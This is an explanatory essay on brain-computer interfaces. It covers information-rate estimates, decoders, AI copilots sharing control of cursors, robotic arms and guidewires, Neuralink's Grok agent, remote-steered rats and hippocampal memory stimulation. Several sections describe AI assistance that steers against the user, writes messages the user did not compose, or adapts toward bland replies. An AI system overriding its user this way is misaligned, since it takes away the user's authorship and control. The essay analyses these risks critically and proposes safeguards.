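Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. They start with an advanced typist who copies 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters per word. A random letter from a keyboard would carry nearly five bits, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second,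 which is about 2¹⁰, or 10 bits.

The method counts only differences that matter to the task, such as which key someone presses, but not small differences in how hard they press it. Formally, the information rate is the uncertainty about a person's next action, minus the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the task and everything the person had done so far. The remaining uncertainty comes from noise, such as typing errors.

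To check whether slow fingers were the obstacle, Zheng and Meister looked at people who inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a record holder who inspected it for 5.5 seconds took in about 12 bits per second. A champion who memorized a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Both tasks require memory as well as perception, so neither measures thought alone, but the results make it less likely that people think much faster than their hands can move.

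Zheng and Meister calculate that the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, roughly 100 million times the rate of behaviour. They think no one has explained why the brain uses so little of this information. Since conscious choices seem to be the slow part, they predict that Musk would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second and could "just use a telephone" instead.

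### Objections to the estimate

The number is approximate. In the studies that Zheng and Meister collected, rates range from about 5 bits per second for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. Estimates vary even for speech alone. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites about 39 bits per second when researchers count speech sounds and about 13 when they count words. The higher value includes more of the redundancy in language. Zheng and Meister accept such differences because a factor of four hardly matters beside a factor of 100 million. Such differences matter more to an engineer who wants to know whether an implant could double the speed of speech.

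Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objects that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. He told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarizes a published comment in which he and Pruszynski argue that this unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

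Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a form of learning. For example, kittens raised among vertical stripes adapted to a narrower range of angles, a change that Zheng and Meister estimate at about two bits of information. This doesn't answer Sauerbrei's objection about walking. He is right about implants that restore natural movement, which would need either many more signals or a machine that handles balance by itself. His objection is weaker for communication, and he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight".

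In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle calculates that it takes about 465 bits per second to describe a person's posture, using 14 groups of joints, 10 positions for each and 10 readings a second. Angle has a commercial interest, since his company, Paradromics, makes implants. His figure is the capacity needed to record any sequence of postures, including ones that nobody would choose or could perform, so it does not show that people select 465 bits of movement every second.

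His second point, that a decoder may need detailed recordings to find a slow stream of intentions, is stronger. A speed camera similarly needs a detailed picture to read a number plate with only a few characters. T15's electrodes take 7.68 million voltage readings a second, from which the system produces slightly less than one word. Angle also argues that people want more from an implant than efficient commands. A paralysed person could ask a robot for a sip of beer in a few words, but might prefer to move the arm that lifts the glass.

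### Electrodes, decoder or person

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes how much an interface can record, how much a decoder can extract from the recording, and how much a person can select and confirm. Improving one of these helps only as long as another isn't limiting the system.

For sensors outside the skull, the quality of the recording usually limits decoding. Decoders can't recover details that the skull has blurred, as the difference between EEG and magnetoencephalography suggests. More electrodes may also help inside the skull. *The evolution of speech communication devices for anarthria* describes two people who lost their speech after strokes. Their systems classified words with 87.7 and 98.5 per cent accuracy. The person with the better result had more electrodes, spaced more closely, which the review credits for the difference. But with only two people,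 a difference in their injuries could also explain it.

Arbaugh's case shows how much the decoder can contribute. Some of the threads pulled out of his brain in the weeks after surgery, and his cursor control worsened. Neuralink reported that after it changed how the software processed the signals and translated them into movement, he did better than before, even with fewer working electrodes. Practice and a better interface probably helped too. For T15, a new cursor decoder cut daily calibration from about 17 minutes to 9 without reducing performance.

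T15's own pace already limits how fast he can speak through his implant. When he copied sentences silently, he produced 49.7 words a minute with 3.5 per cent of them wrong, so a perfect decoder would have added fewer than two correct words a minute. By contrast, with the same implant, he was about 19 words a minute faster when he copied sentences silently than when he made sounds, and silent speech took him less effort. The technology still matters, because the decoder was less accurate with silent speech, and better recordings might let him speak faster without more errors.

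The present limit therefore depends on the system. Sensors limit most devices outside the skull, decoding still limits accuracy in free conversation, and the effort of attempting speech limits T15's speed. If future implants remove that effort, the next limit will probably be how quickly people can form and choose their words.

### Restoring an ability and exceeding it

An implant can restore a great deal without coming close to this last limit. T15's 56 words a minute carry about 4.7 bits per second by Zheng and Meister's method, less than half the advanced typist's rate and about a third of the rate of ordinary speech. But he had managed under 7 words a minute before, and 56 is faster than the average for typing on a smartphone, which *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* gives as 36. Zheng and Meister suggest that most paralysed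 people could dictate to a computer instead, which is sensible for those who can speak, but T15 cannot.

None of these results shows anyone communicating faster than healthy speech. Neuralink's 75 words a minute would have to more than double to reach 160, the speed of healthy speech. Up to that speed, engineers are restoring a pace at which people are known to compose sentences, but going beyond it would require people to compose faster than they normally speak. Jiang considers it an open question whether the brain contains a faster stream of plans or meanings, since existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies. Evidence of such a stream would be a person who kept composing new sentences faster than people talk and confirmed that the sentences were what he or she meant.

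Checking an implant's output before sending it can limit how fast a user communicates. The brain prepares words that a speaker then rejects, and a more sensitive implant would pick up more of them. If it produced 300 words a minute, a user who reads 250 words a minute could not keep up while checking every word. Skipping the check would be faster, but the implant might send words that the user had decided not to say.

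## When AI completes what the brain signal leaves out

An AI system can supply parts of a message or movement that the user's brain signal does not specify. A language model can correct the words a decoder produces, or add words of its own. An AI "copilot" can infer which target the user is heading for and help steer a cursor or robotic arm towards it. An AI agent can carry out a whole task from a short request. As the AI takes on more, the user has less to do but also decides fewer of the details.

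### Words that the user did not attempt

T15's language models choose among words that resemble the sounds he tried to make. *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an EEG spelling system in which a language model corrects errors and goes further by finishing sentences with words that the user has not tried to spell.

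A sentence of 11 words, T15's average, carries about 55 bits by Zheng and Meister's method. If a language model suggests four complete sentences and the user picks one, the choice conveys at most two bits. That choice may settle the important question, such as whether to accept an invitation, but the model has supplied the tone, the reasons and any promises.

Brad Smith, a Neuralink user who cannot speak, has used Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, to help draft messages. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* quotes a reply on X in which he said he was "typing this straight from my brain", and notes that it contains several em-dashes, which chatbots use often. This is weak evidence, because people use them too, but readers have nothing better to go on. The neurologist Eran Klein called the arrangement a trade-off between speed and accuracy. A low word error rate would not show that a message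 is accurate in this sense, because a suggested reply can be free of errors and still not be what Smith would have said.

### Steering when user and AI disagree

In shared control, the user and an AI system each contribute part of a command. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give a common formula for combining the two:

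u = (1 − a)·u_user + a·u_AI

Here u_user is the command decoded from the user, u_AI is the AI's command, and u is what the device receives. All three may be speeds, positions or forces. The weight *a* runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the AI does.

Suppose the user wants a cup on the left, but the AI has inferred that the target is a glass on the right. Each commands full speed in its own direction, so u_user is −1 and u_AI is +1, which gives u = 2a − 1. If *a* is 0.3, the arm moves left at 40 per cent of full speed. At 0.5 it stands still, and at 0.6 it moves right at 20 per cent of full speed, against the user's wishes.

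The AI needs less weight to take control when the user's signal is weak. If the user pushes with a fraction *s* of the AI's strength, the arm follows the AI once the AI's weight *a* exceeds s/(1 + s). This threshold is 0.33 for a user at half the AI's strength and 0.17 for a user at a fifth. People with faint signals need the most help, but they can lose control even when the AI's weight is small.

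When both push equally hard in the same direction, u is 1 whatever the value of *a*, so the trial gives no information about who is in control. Most of the successes counted in a success rate can be trials like this. Suppose the AI in each of two systems infers the right target in 90 trials out of 100. The first system always follows the AI and succeeds 90 times. The second lets the user prevail more often, and succeeds in 81 of the 90 trials where the AI is right and 8 of the 10 where it is wrong, or 89 in all. The success rates are nearly the same, but users of the first system never get anything the AI did not expect.

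Designers can also let *a* vary. According to Farhadi and colleagues, it typically rises with the AI's confidence in its inference. This helps if the confidence is justified, but it also gives more control to an AI that is confidently wrong.

### A copilot for scalp recordings

Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested EEG-based shared control with one participant whose legs were paralysed by a spinal cord injury and three healthy participants. In the cursor task, they had 24 seconds to reach one of eight targets arranged in a circle and stay on it for half a second. The copilot raised the paralysed participant's rate of hitting targets 3.9-fold. The review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives an average gain of 2.1-fold for the healthy participants.

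A second task used a robotic arm above a table with four blocks and four crosses, which a camera system located. Without the copilot, participants had to hover over the right spot to make the arm grasp or release a block. With it, the arm did so automatically within 2.54 cm of a block or cross. These are the results for moving a single block:

| Participant | Successes without copilot | Successes with copilot |
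|---|---|---|
| Paralysed | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Healthy, first | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Healthy, second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Healthy, third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

Press reports focused on a longer task, in which participants moved all four blocks in a set order. This Life Mag's *An AI Copilot Quadrupled the Performance of This Wearable Brain-Reading Device* (2025) states that the paralysed participant succeeded 93 per cent of the time with the copilot and could not complete the task without it. That is much higher than the 10 successes out of 32 in single-block trials, but those trials ended as soon as the participant put the block down anywhere, whereas in the longer task the participant could pick up a misplaced block and try again. The participant did the longer task seven times. No whole number of successes out of seven makes 93 per cent, so the figure probably means that 26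 of the 28 blocks ended up on the right cross.

The user must have contributed a good deal to this result. The camera showed the AI where the blocks were but not which one the researchers had asked for, and a random arrangement would put only one block in four on the right cross. During training, Lee and colleagues also displayed each instruction, such as "left leg", at a position unrelated to the movement, so that the decoder could not simply follow the participants' eyes.

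The copilot's actions conflicted with what the participant wanted three times. These incidents occurred in the four of seven sequences that used an earlier version of the copilot, which also considered the participant's steering direction. Twice it failed to release a block over a cross that the arm had reached, and once it picked up the wrong block. Lee and colleagues kept these trials in their results, but three incidents are too few to measure how often the user prevails.

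The gains also apply to a selected group. Two other people with spinal cord injuries stopped after a day of testing because their attempted leg movements did not produce clear enough EEG signals. The copilot can amplify a weak command, but only if the EEG picks up some signal of it. Mark Cook of the University of Melbourne told *Nature* that researchers should be careful about how much control they give the AI in such systems.

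### Eight ways to share a guidewire

*Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues, 2026) compared many more ways of dividing control, though without a brain interface. To remove a blood clot from the brain, a doctor threads a thin guidewire through the arteries, advancing it and rotating it to choose the right branch. Eleven clinicians and two medical students did part of this procedure in a plastic model of a patient's arteries, with four minutes to reach the target.

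| Who controls the guidewire | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 100% |
| Person, through a robot | 95% |
| Person, through a robot, with AI advice on a screen | 92–97% |
| Person advances, AI rotates | 92–97% |
| Person rotates, AI advances | 38% |
| AI takes over for a fixed section | 92% |
| AI takes over while the person holds down a button | 97% |
| AI alone | 23% |

The AI had learned only in a simulation, where it succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Fischer and colleagues conclude that collaboration made an imperfect AI usable, and suggest that shared control may last instead of being a step towards full autonomy. Collaboration did make the AI usable, but people using the robot without AI did about as well, and no form of shared control was significantly faster. In the version with the button, users could also succeed by taking control back when the AI went wrong. The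 success rate can therefore be high even when the AI is poor or the user contributes little.

The clinician and the AI could split advance and rotation in two ways. When the AI advanced the wire, it could push into the wrong branch before the clinician had finished turning the tip. A clinician who advanced the wire could wait for the AI to find the right angle, or stop before a junction. Each controlled one movement in both versions, but only the one advancing the wire could prevent a mistake by holding still.

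Clinicians generally reported a lower workload when the AI could take over completely for a while, although no difference between any two modes was statistically reliable. Eight of the 11 still preferred working by hand. The clinicians always worked by hand last, so practising the route in the other modes may have improved their manual results. If the AI fails, clinicians can use their own manual skills, whereas the paralysed participant in the copilot study could not successfully move a block without AI help.

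### Neuralink's Grok test

In October 2026, Neuralink connected its implant to a Grok agent that operates a computer. A man with ALS, who can no longer speak or move independently, silently says "Hey Neuralink" and then his request. The agent takes control of the operating system and carries out the request. According to *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли*, engineers tested the prototype during a 72-hour session at his home.

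GSMinfo's *Neuralink дозволила людині розмовляти телефоном силою думки* explains that the system recognizes signals linked to attempts to form particular words, so the agent does not act on whatever passes through the man's mind. In the same session, the engineers replaced the button that started and stopped decoding with software that detects when he is trying to speak. This helps someone who is losing the use of his muscles. But it also removes a deliberate action that separated speaking to the computer from merely rehearsing a sentence, so the number of false starts matters a great deal.

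Neuralink has not published a figure for how often the agent completes a task correctly. The demonstration showed that one participant could give the agent a task and that the agent could operate his computer. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that the company gave no detailed figures for speed, accuracy in recognizing commands or the reliability of the connection to Grok. Neuralink's figure of 75 words a minute measures speech decoding, not the agent's performance.

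That figure came with an error rate of 5.8 per cent, at which nearly half of all ten-word requests could contain a wrong word. A language model can usually handle "a" in place of "the". But if it receives "fifty" instead of "fifteen", nothing in the sentence may reveal the mistake, and the agent may order fifty items instead of fifteen.

A useful test would record the intended request, the decoded request and the agent's actions separately. Researchers could then tell whether the decoder decoded the request incorrectly or the agent misinterpreted a correctly decoded one. The test would also count actions that nobody requested and how often the user stopped one.

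### Good performance and the user's intention

In *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Nagarajan (2026) argues that high scores for decoding or task completion do not show that the output preserves the user's intention, authorship or control. The decoder and the AI assistance together produce the final sentence or movement. A fluent completion may differ from what the user meant, and an arm may reach its target mainly because the AI steered it.

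Nagarajan is particularly concerned about systems that adapt. Suppose a system learns from how quickly its user accepts suggestions. When he is tired in the evening, he accepts bland replies because correcting them takes too much effort. The system counts these quick acceptances as success and offers more bland replies, so he produces messages faster, but they sound less and less like him. She calls this "neuroadaptive overfitting". Her definition requires the assistance to change over time, so it excludes a system that helps too much from the beginning.

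To test for it, she proposes keeping the decoded brain signals the same and varying only the assistance. For example, researchers could pass one recording through a decoder alone, a decoder with completion, and a decoder that completes only when the evidence is strong. They would then ask the user which sentences he meant and would call his own. This should work well for text, but it is harder for a cursor because users steer by what they see and would have produced different signals if the cursor had moved differently.

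Nagarajan's article presents no experiment, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. She also accepts that fast assistance is essential in practice because it reduces fatigue and makes up for slow signals, and that some users may prefer speed to detailed control. Her argument holds without data, though, because a measure of fluency would give the same result whether or not the user agreed with the sentence.

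Chen and colleagues argue for giving AI a larger role, which they call brain-agent collaboration. Current interfaces are slow and need lengthy calibration, and 15 to 30 per cent of people cannot control them reliably even after extensive training. An agent could plan, use other programs and adapt to its user instead of only translating signals. In one of their examples, an AI tutor estimates from EEG how engaged a student is and adjusts the difficulty of the lesson. That may be useful, but the student has not asked for an easier lesson, and the tutor may mistake hard thinking about something it said earlier for a lack of engagement.

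Chen and colleagues also consider the serious objection that language models sometimes invent things, so users would have to watch the agent constantly and correct it through the same slow interface that made them need it. They reply that models are becoming more reliable, that agents can express uncertainty and ask for clarification, and that agents can learn from corrections. Only the first reduces the user's work straight away, because questions take time to answer and corrections have to pass through the interface. The case for collaboration is therefore strongest for long tasks whose result is easy to check, such as finding a document, and weakest for short personal messages, where explaining a mistake may take longer than writing the sentence.

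### What the safeguards cost

The simplest safeguard is to have the user confirm each sentence. At 56 words a minute, an 11-word sentence takes about 12 seconds. Another three seconds to read and confirm it would lower the rate to about 45 words a minute. Confirming only one sentence in ten would keep the rate near 55, but the system would have to recognize which sentence needs checking. Nagarajan suggests deciding this by how uncertain the decoder is and how much harm an error could do. An agent could likewise open files without asking but stop for confirmation before it sends, pays or deletes. This is much better than asking at every step, which could take longer than the task itself.

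A confirmation can also fail if it passes through the same decoder. If the decoder is right 95 per cent of the time, it turns one "no" in 20 into a "yes". Requiring two confirmations reduces this to one in 400, provided the errors are independent, but the system then misses nearly 10 per cent of genuine approvals. A separate signal, such as an eye movement, would be better for people who can still make one. T15 can correct his sentences this way, and Card and colleagues describe his long use of the system, which suggests that at least one person finds regular checking bearable.

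Users need enough warning to override the AI. In some of the copilot trials, the arm moved at no more than 4 cm a second. To give the user three seconds to override a grasp at that top speed, the system would have to announce it when the arm was still 12 cm away. That is about the distance between neighbouring blocks, so it may not yet be clear which block the user wants. Slowing the arm near an object would give the user more time, but the grasp would take longer.

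The button in the catheter study makes a warning unnecessary, because the AI acts only while the clinician holds the button down. Letting go is quick and needs no explanation. A paralysed user would need a substitute, such as a brain signal sustained throughout the movement. Sustaining the signal is tiring, and lapses would interrupt movements the user wants to continue.

Users could also adjust the assistance, choosing a low *a* for a conversation with a friend and a high one for filling in a form. But a limit on *a* protects people unequally. A user at full strength prevails over the AI whenever *a* is below 0.5, while a user at a fifth of that strength needs *a* below 0.17, where the AI can do little to help. A reliable way to stop the device is probably more useful to such users than a low *a*.

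Researchers can run trials in which the user and the AI disagree before the device is used daily, so the trials don't disrupt that use. They would let the participant choose a target, make the AI aim at a different one in some trials without saying which trials, and count how often the participant gets the chosen target. Runs with the AI alone and the user alone would show what each contributes. Testing with a cursor is safer than testing with a robotic arm. The trials can be frustrating, and a person who knows about them may resist the AI more than usual, but without them developers have little basis for claiming that the user is in control.

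### Who answers for the result

People are already held responsible for words they did not write. A politician is responsible for a speechwriter's sentence because she could have read it and crossed it out. By the same reasoning, a user who reads a suggested reply and sends it is responsible for it, even if his choice conveyed only two bits of information. This reasoning fails when he had no realistic chance to check or reject the reply, for example because the system sent it automatically or because rejecting it would have taken several minutes of exhausting work.

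Movements leave less time for approval. An arm may swing towards the wrong cup and spill hot coffee on a visitor even though the user was trying to steer it the other way throughout. Farhadi and colleagues want the human to remain the leader, setting the objectives, monitoring the system and intervening, partly because this preserves accountability. But it doesn't preserve accountability if the user cannot intervene in time. Responsibility for the spill should then fall mainly on the company that designed the copilot, or on whoever set *a* so high. If the user saw the arm going wrong and could easily have stopped it, he shares the responsibility.

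Settling such cases requires a record of the decoded command, the AI's command, the value of *a* and any confirmation. The law may also have to decide whether the AI owes its user loyalty. The record would be sensitive because it comes from the user's brain activity, and it could expose him as well as protect him. Without it, he cannot easily show that an offensive sentence came from the language model, or that a sentence was his own when a relative or doctor dismisses it as the machine's.

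Telling the other person about the AI's role is a partial remedy. In Neuralink's test, the system could begin a phone call with a greeting saying that the caller is using an assistive communication device. This explains the synthetic voice, but the listener still doesn't know whether the caller chose the words. A caller who has to explain that in every conversation also loses some of the ease the implant gave him.

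## Sending signals into the brain: rat cyborgs and memory implants

Machines can also send signals into the brain. Adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's disease do this to steady a patient's movements, but signals can also convey a direction, a sensation or perhaps part of a memory. Researchers have made the most progress with directions, in experiments on rats.

### Steering a rat

For *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (2002), Talwar, Xu, Hawley and colleagues trained rats with brain stimulation instead of sounds and food. According to Science News' *Rescue Rat*, the Brooklyn team fitted five rats with electrodes and a backpack of electronics. Some electrodes were in the brain areas that process touch from the whiskers, where a pulse feels like a touch on the left or right. Others were in the medial forebrain bundle, nerve fibres that form part of the brain's reward system.

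As a rat approached a turning, the operator stimulated one of the whisker areas. If the rat turned towards the apparent touch, the operator stimulated the medial forebrain bundle as a reward. Talwar said the rats learned this in 5 or 10 minutes. The reward also kept them moving forward, even up steps or off a ledge. The rats first learned on a tight figure-eight course. Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control* reports that operators could still guide them in the open. Genome Biology (2002) reports a range of up to 500 metres.

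The rat feels the pulses as a touch and turns because turning has brought a reward before. It controls its own legs as it walks and climbs, so the operator has to send very little information. A route with ten junctions and two choices at each requires only ten bits.

Talwar hoped such rats could search collapsed buildings. Robin Murphy, who develops rescue robots, doubted it. She asked how anyone would guide a rat that was out of sight, and whether the reward would keep it on task among distractions. She also pointed out that disaster sites can be too hot or have too little oxygen for an animal, and was uneasy about sending one into danger. Her question about guiding an unseen rat still applies, because several later experiments relied on a camera above the maze, which rescuers would not have in rubble.

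### Cyborg intelligence

Zhaohui Wu, Gang Pan and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China turned rat steering into a research programme, which they named "cyborg intelligence" in 2013. *Intelligence-Augmented Rat Cyborgs in Maze Solving* (Yu, Pan and colleagues, 2016) defines the programme's aim as deeply integrating machine and biological intelligence by connecting machines and living beings through neural interfaces. The term covers signals sent both into and out of the brain. In IEEE's *Cyborg Rats and Monkey Mind Control*, Pan lists rats that respond to a camera or to spoken commands, and a monkey whose brain signals controlled four gestures of a robotic hand.

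Calling a steered rat a "cyborg" is a later use of the word. Clynes and Kline wanted devices to keep the body stable without conscious attention, so that the traveller would be free to explore. The rat's implant does not stabilise its body, and the cues work only if the rat feels and follows them. The division of labour is also nearly reversed, since the machine helps choose the route and the rat does the routine work of getting there.

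### Six rats, fourteen mazes and an algorithm

Yu and colleagues tested whether a computer could make a rat better at solving mazes. Their wooden maze had 10 × 10 cells, each 15 cm square, and movable walls. The rat always started in the bottom-left cell and had to reach the top-right cell, which held water as a reward and peanut butter for its smell. The rats had little to drink between sessions, so they wanted the water. Six rats solved 14 mazes alone, then solved the same 14 with the computer's help.

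The computer had no map of the maze at the start. A camera tracked the rat, and the program recorded the walls of the cells it had explored. From this record it could identify dead ends, including some that the rat had not yet entered. For example, if walls seen from neighbouring cells close off three sides of an unvisited cell, there is no need to look inside. The program intervened in three situations:

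1. If it had found a stretch that every route to the target must use, it guided the rat there by the shortest path.
2. If the rat was about to enter a dead end, it turned the rat away.
3. If the rat was going round in a loop, it guided the rat along the shortest path to its current destination.

At other times the rat chose its own way. A human expert watched the program's guidance on a screen and sent the left and right signals. Yu and colleagues argue that the expert added no intelligence, because the computer did all the path-finding. That is mostly fair, although timing a signal for a moving rat takes some skill. The rats received reward stimulation only at the target, with or without help.

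The algorithm also solved the mazes without a rat. It moved from cell to cell, avoiding known dead ends and otherwise preferring either left or right turns. Yu and colleagues averaged its results for the two preferences. The table gives averages over the 14 mazes and, where rats took part, over the six rats.

| Measure | Rat alone | Algorithm alone | Rat with computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, counting repeat visits to a cell | 115.7 | 77.8 | 71.2 |
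| Coverage, or number of different cells visited | 59.7 | 60.5 | 52.3 |
| Time, compared with the rat alone | – | Not measured | 45% less |

All six rats improved on all three measures, but the improvement was statistically reliable for only five rats in steps, four in maze coverage and four in time. With help, the rats did not take reliably fewer steps than the algorithm, but all six covered less of the maze than it did.

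The computer mainly stopped the rats from going over the same ground. With its help, they took 38 per cent fewer steps but visited only 12 per cent fewer different cells, so their average number of visits to each cell in their path fell from about 1.9 to about 1.4. Yu and colleagues had noticed that unaided rats wandered between neighbouring cells and sometimes returned to the start.

### Combined intelligence or better instructions

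In their commentary *The promise of cyborg intelligence*, Brown and Brown (2016), a psychologist and an engineer, thought the rats' aided performance probably combined tendencies of the rat and the algorithm. But they found the comparison hard to interpret for several reasons.

Every rat had solved the mazes alone before it solved them with help, so practice could explain part of the improvement. Yu and colleagues had left at least four days between the two runs, given the rats other mazes in the meantime and washed the maze to remove smells. They also ran two tests with five new mazes each. In one, the rats ran with help first and then alone. In the other, they ran alone first and then with help in a mirror image of each maze. The rats took fewer steps with help in every maze, so practice probably doesn't explain the whole effect. However, these tests used only the two rats whose steps had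 fallen most in the main experiment.

Brown and Brown also noted that nobody could tell how completely the rats had followed the instructions. The algorithm that guided the rats had extra rules about loops and unavoidable stretches that the algorithm running alone did not have. A difference between the aided rats and the algorithm alone could therefore come from the rats or from the extra rules.

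The target's fixed position is probably the most important problem. After a week of training, a rat could have learned to head up and to the right, and it could smell the peanut butter. When the algorithm ran alone, it favoured left or right turns regardless of where the target was. The aided rats' smaller coverage is the best evidence that they contributed something to the route, but a program that preferred cells nearer the target might do as well without a rat. Yu and colleagues could have tested this by running such a program alone and by moving the target for the rats.

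The experiment therefore shows clearly that rats solve mazes better with good instructions, just as drivers in a strange city do better with a navigation system. It gives weaker evidence that the combination is more intelligent than its parts. The comparison took place on a flat floor, but a steered rat would have a clearer advantage on rough ground, where it can climb and balance in places a wheeled robot cannot cross.

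### A computer that decides the rewards

In a second Zhejiang study, the computer influenced the rats' choices through reward alone, without a human operator. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Maze learning by a hybrid brain-computer system*, used mazes with six decision points. A program tracked the rat and calculated how valuable each position was for reaching the exit. For example, if the exit is worth 10 and each step away from it multiplies the value by 0.9, the positions before it are worth 9, 8.1, 7.3 and so on. The closer the rat came to the exit, the stronger the stimulation it received.

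With this help, rats learned the correct path by the third trial on average, compared with the sixth for rats without stimulation. In another test, a camera on the rat's head recognized landmarks at the correct turnings and triggered a reward. These rats needed two trials instead of five, and did about as well when a mask blocked their eyes and whiskers. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that machine intelligence can make up for lost senses. But the experimenters had placed the landmarks themselves, so the camera was relaying an answer they already knew.

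Wu and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked an important control, a rat that receives the same pulses as its partner regardless of its own choices. Reward stimulation might speed up learning simply by making rats more eager. The effect did outlast the stimulation. Rats that had finished eight trials still remembered the path after the experimenters removed their backpacks.

### Touch for a robotic arm

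Stimulation can also give people information to use for their own purposes. Axios' *Brain-controlled robotic arm transmits feeling, improves performance* (2021) reports that a car accident in 2004 left Nathan Copeland paralysed and without feeling in most of his body. He learned to control a robotic arm through an implant, but at first he had to look to tell whether its hand had touched something.

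In *A brain-computer interface that evokes tactile sensations improves robotic arm control* (2021), researchers recorded from Copeland's motor cortex to move the arm and stimulated his somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, to let him feel contact. The median time he took to grasp and move an object fell from 20.9 to 10.2 seconds, according to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news service, but only one person took part. Copeland chose what to pick up, and he could look at the hand to check whether a sensation was false.

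Researchers can now reliably convey where a touch is and how strong it is, but not yet the full feel of an object. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation*, three men with paralysed arms and legs adjusted the stimulation, without being told its settings, until the sensation suited a virtual object. Later, without seeing the objects, they matched the sensations to them more often than chance, though they confused objects that would feel alike.

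### Strengthening a memory

The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, helps form new memories. Signals pass from one part of it, CA3, to another, CA1. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a mathematical model that predicts a patient's CA1 activity from their CA3 activity. Doctors had already implanted electrodes in the patients' brains to find the source of their epileptic seizures.

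Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes the procedure for eight patients. Each patient saw an image and, after a short delay, picked it out from several others. The researchers recorded the patients' brain activity and used the correct answers to work out a firing pattern for successful memory. When the patients did the task again, the researchers stimulated CA1 with that pattern while an image was on the screen.

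Short-term performance rose by 37 per cent. In a second test, up to 75 minutes after the patients saw the images, recognition rose by 35 per cent. These are relative gains, so a rise from 60 to 82 per cent correct would count as 37 per cent. Hampson described the method as a boost to a patient's memory and "not as a replacement" for it.

Roeder, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Patterned Hippocampal Stimulation Facilitates Memory in Patients*, analysed 25 people from the same pool of patients, so their study is not an independent replication. They tested the original model and a newer one that produced a separate pattern for each category of image. The combined gains were smaller, at 14 to 16 per cent, whether or not the patients had a history of head injury. Patients with impaired memory gained most. They recognized 61.9 per cent of the images without stimulation and 75.5 per cent with the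 intended pattern, but only 56.4 per cent with random or mismatched patterns. This last result suggests that the gain depended on the pattern and not just on the electricity.

However, many of the subgroups had fewer than five patients. Roeder and colleagues also left out pictures of buildings, because the newer model's stimulation had consistently worsened memory for them. They explained that the category was badly designed, but leaving it out makes the average gain look larger.

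Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested the category patterns in 14 patients in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, a follow-up to the 2018 paper of almost the same name. For each patient, they used one fixed pattern per category (animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles). With the matching pattern, memory improved in 9 of 67 combinations of patient and category and worsened in 5. With a pattern from the wrong category, it improved in 7 and worsened in 9. All nine improvements with matching patterns came from the six patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain.

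Each patient had only about six or seven trials with the matching pattern in each category. With so few trials, the study's statistical power, or its chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size, was only about 10 per cent. The method may help some people with poor memory, but the evidence that a pattern represents the idea of "animal" or "tool" is weak.

Stimulation without a personal pattern has had mixed results. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the human amygdala enhances recognition memory*, eight patients received one second of stimulation to the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, just after seeing some of the images. The next day they recognized objects better, but not scenes. *Deep brain stimulation of the hippocampal formation* reports that stimulating the hippocampus and a neighbouring area at fixed frequencies impaired monkeys' memory once the stimulation exceeded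 a threshold. *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks* therefore treats the 2018 result as a proof of concept that researchers still have to test in larger groups and with other tasks.

### Why knowledge is harder to send

A cue can be almost arbitrary because the animal learns what it means. Talwar and colleagues could have trained the rats to turn away from the apparent touch. A signal meant to produce a sensation must be more specific, but the sensory cortex contains a map of the body, so stimulating the right point can feel like a touch on a particular finger.

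No comparable map is available for facts. A person's knowledge of penguins involves what they look like, the word "penguin", the cold places where some of them live and perhaps a visit to a zoo. These associations differ from person to person. Roeder and colleagues met this problem even with simple pictures, because one patient might attend to the penguin and another to the iceberg. A cue only has to be felt, but to insert a new fact, an engineer would have to know how that particular brain stores related facts and how to change the connections between many cells.

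Besides the number of electrodes, another obstacle is working out which signals to send. The 2024 study could stimulate up to 16 channels for four seconds, with at least 50 milliseconds between pulses on a channel. Dividing that time into 50-millisecond slots gives 16 × 80 = 1,280 slots across all channels. If each slot either contains a pulse or doesn't, there are 2¹²⁸⁰ possible patterns, more than enough to give every sentence in a library its own, but nobody knows which patterns a brain would understand, or whether any of them would mean a sentence.

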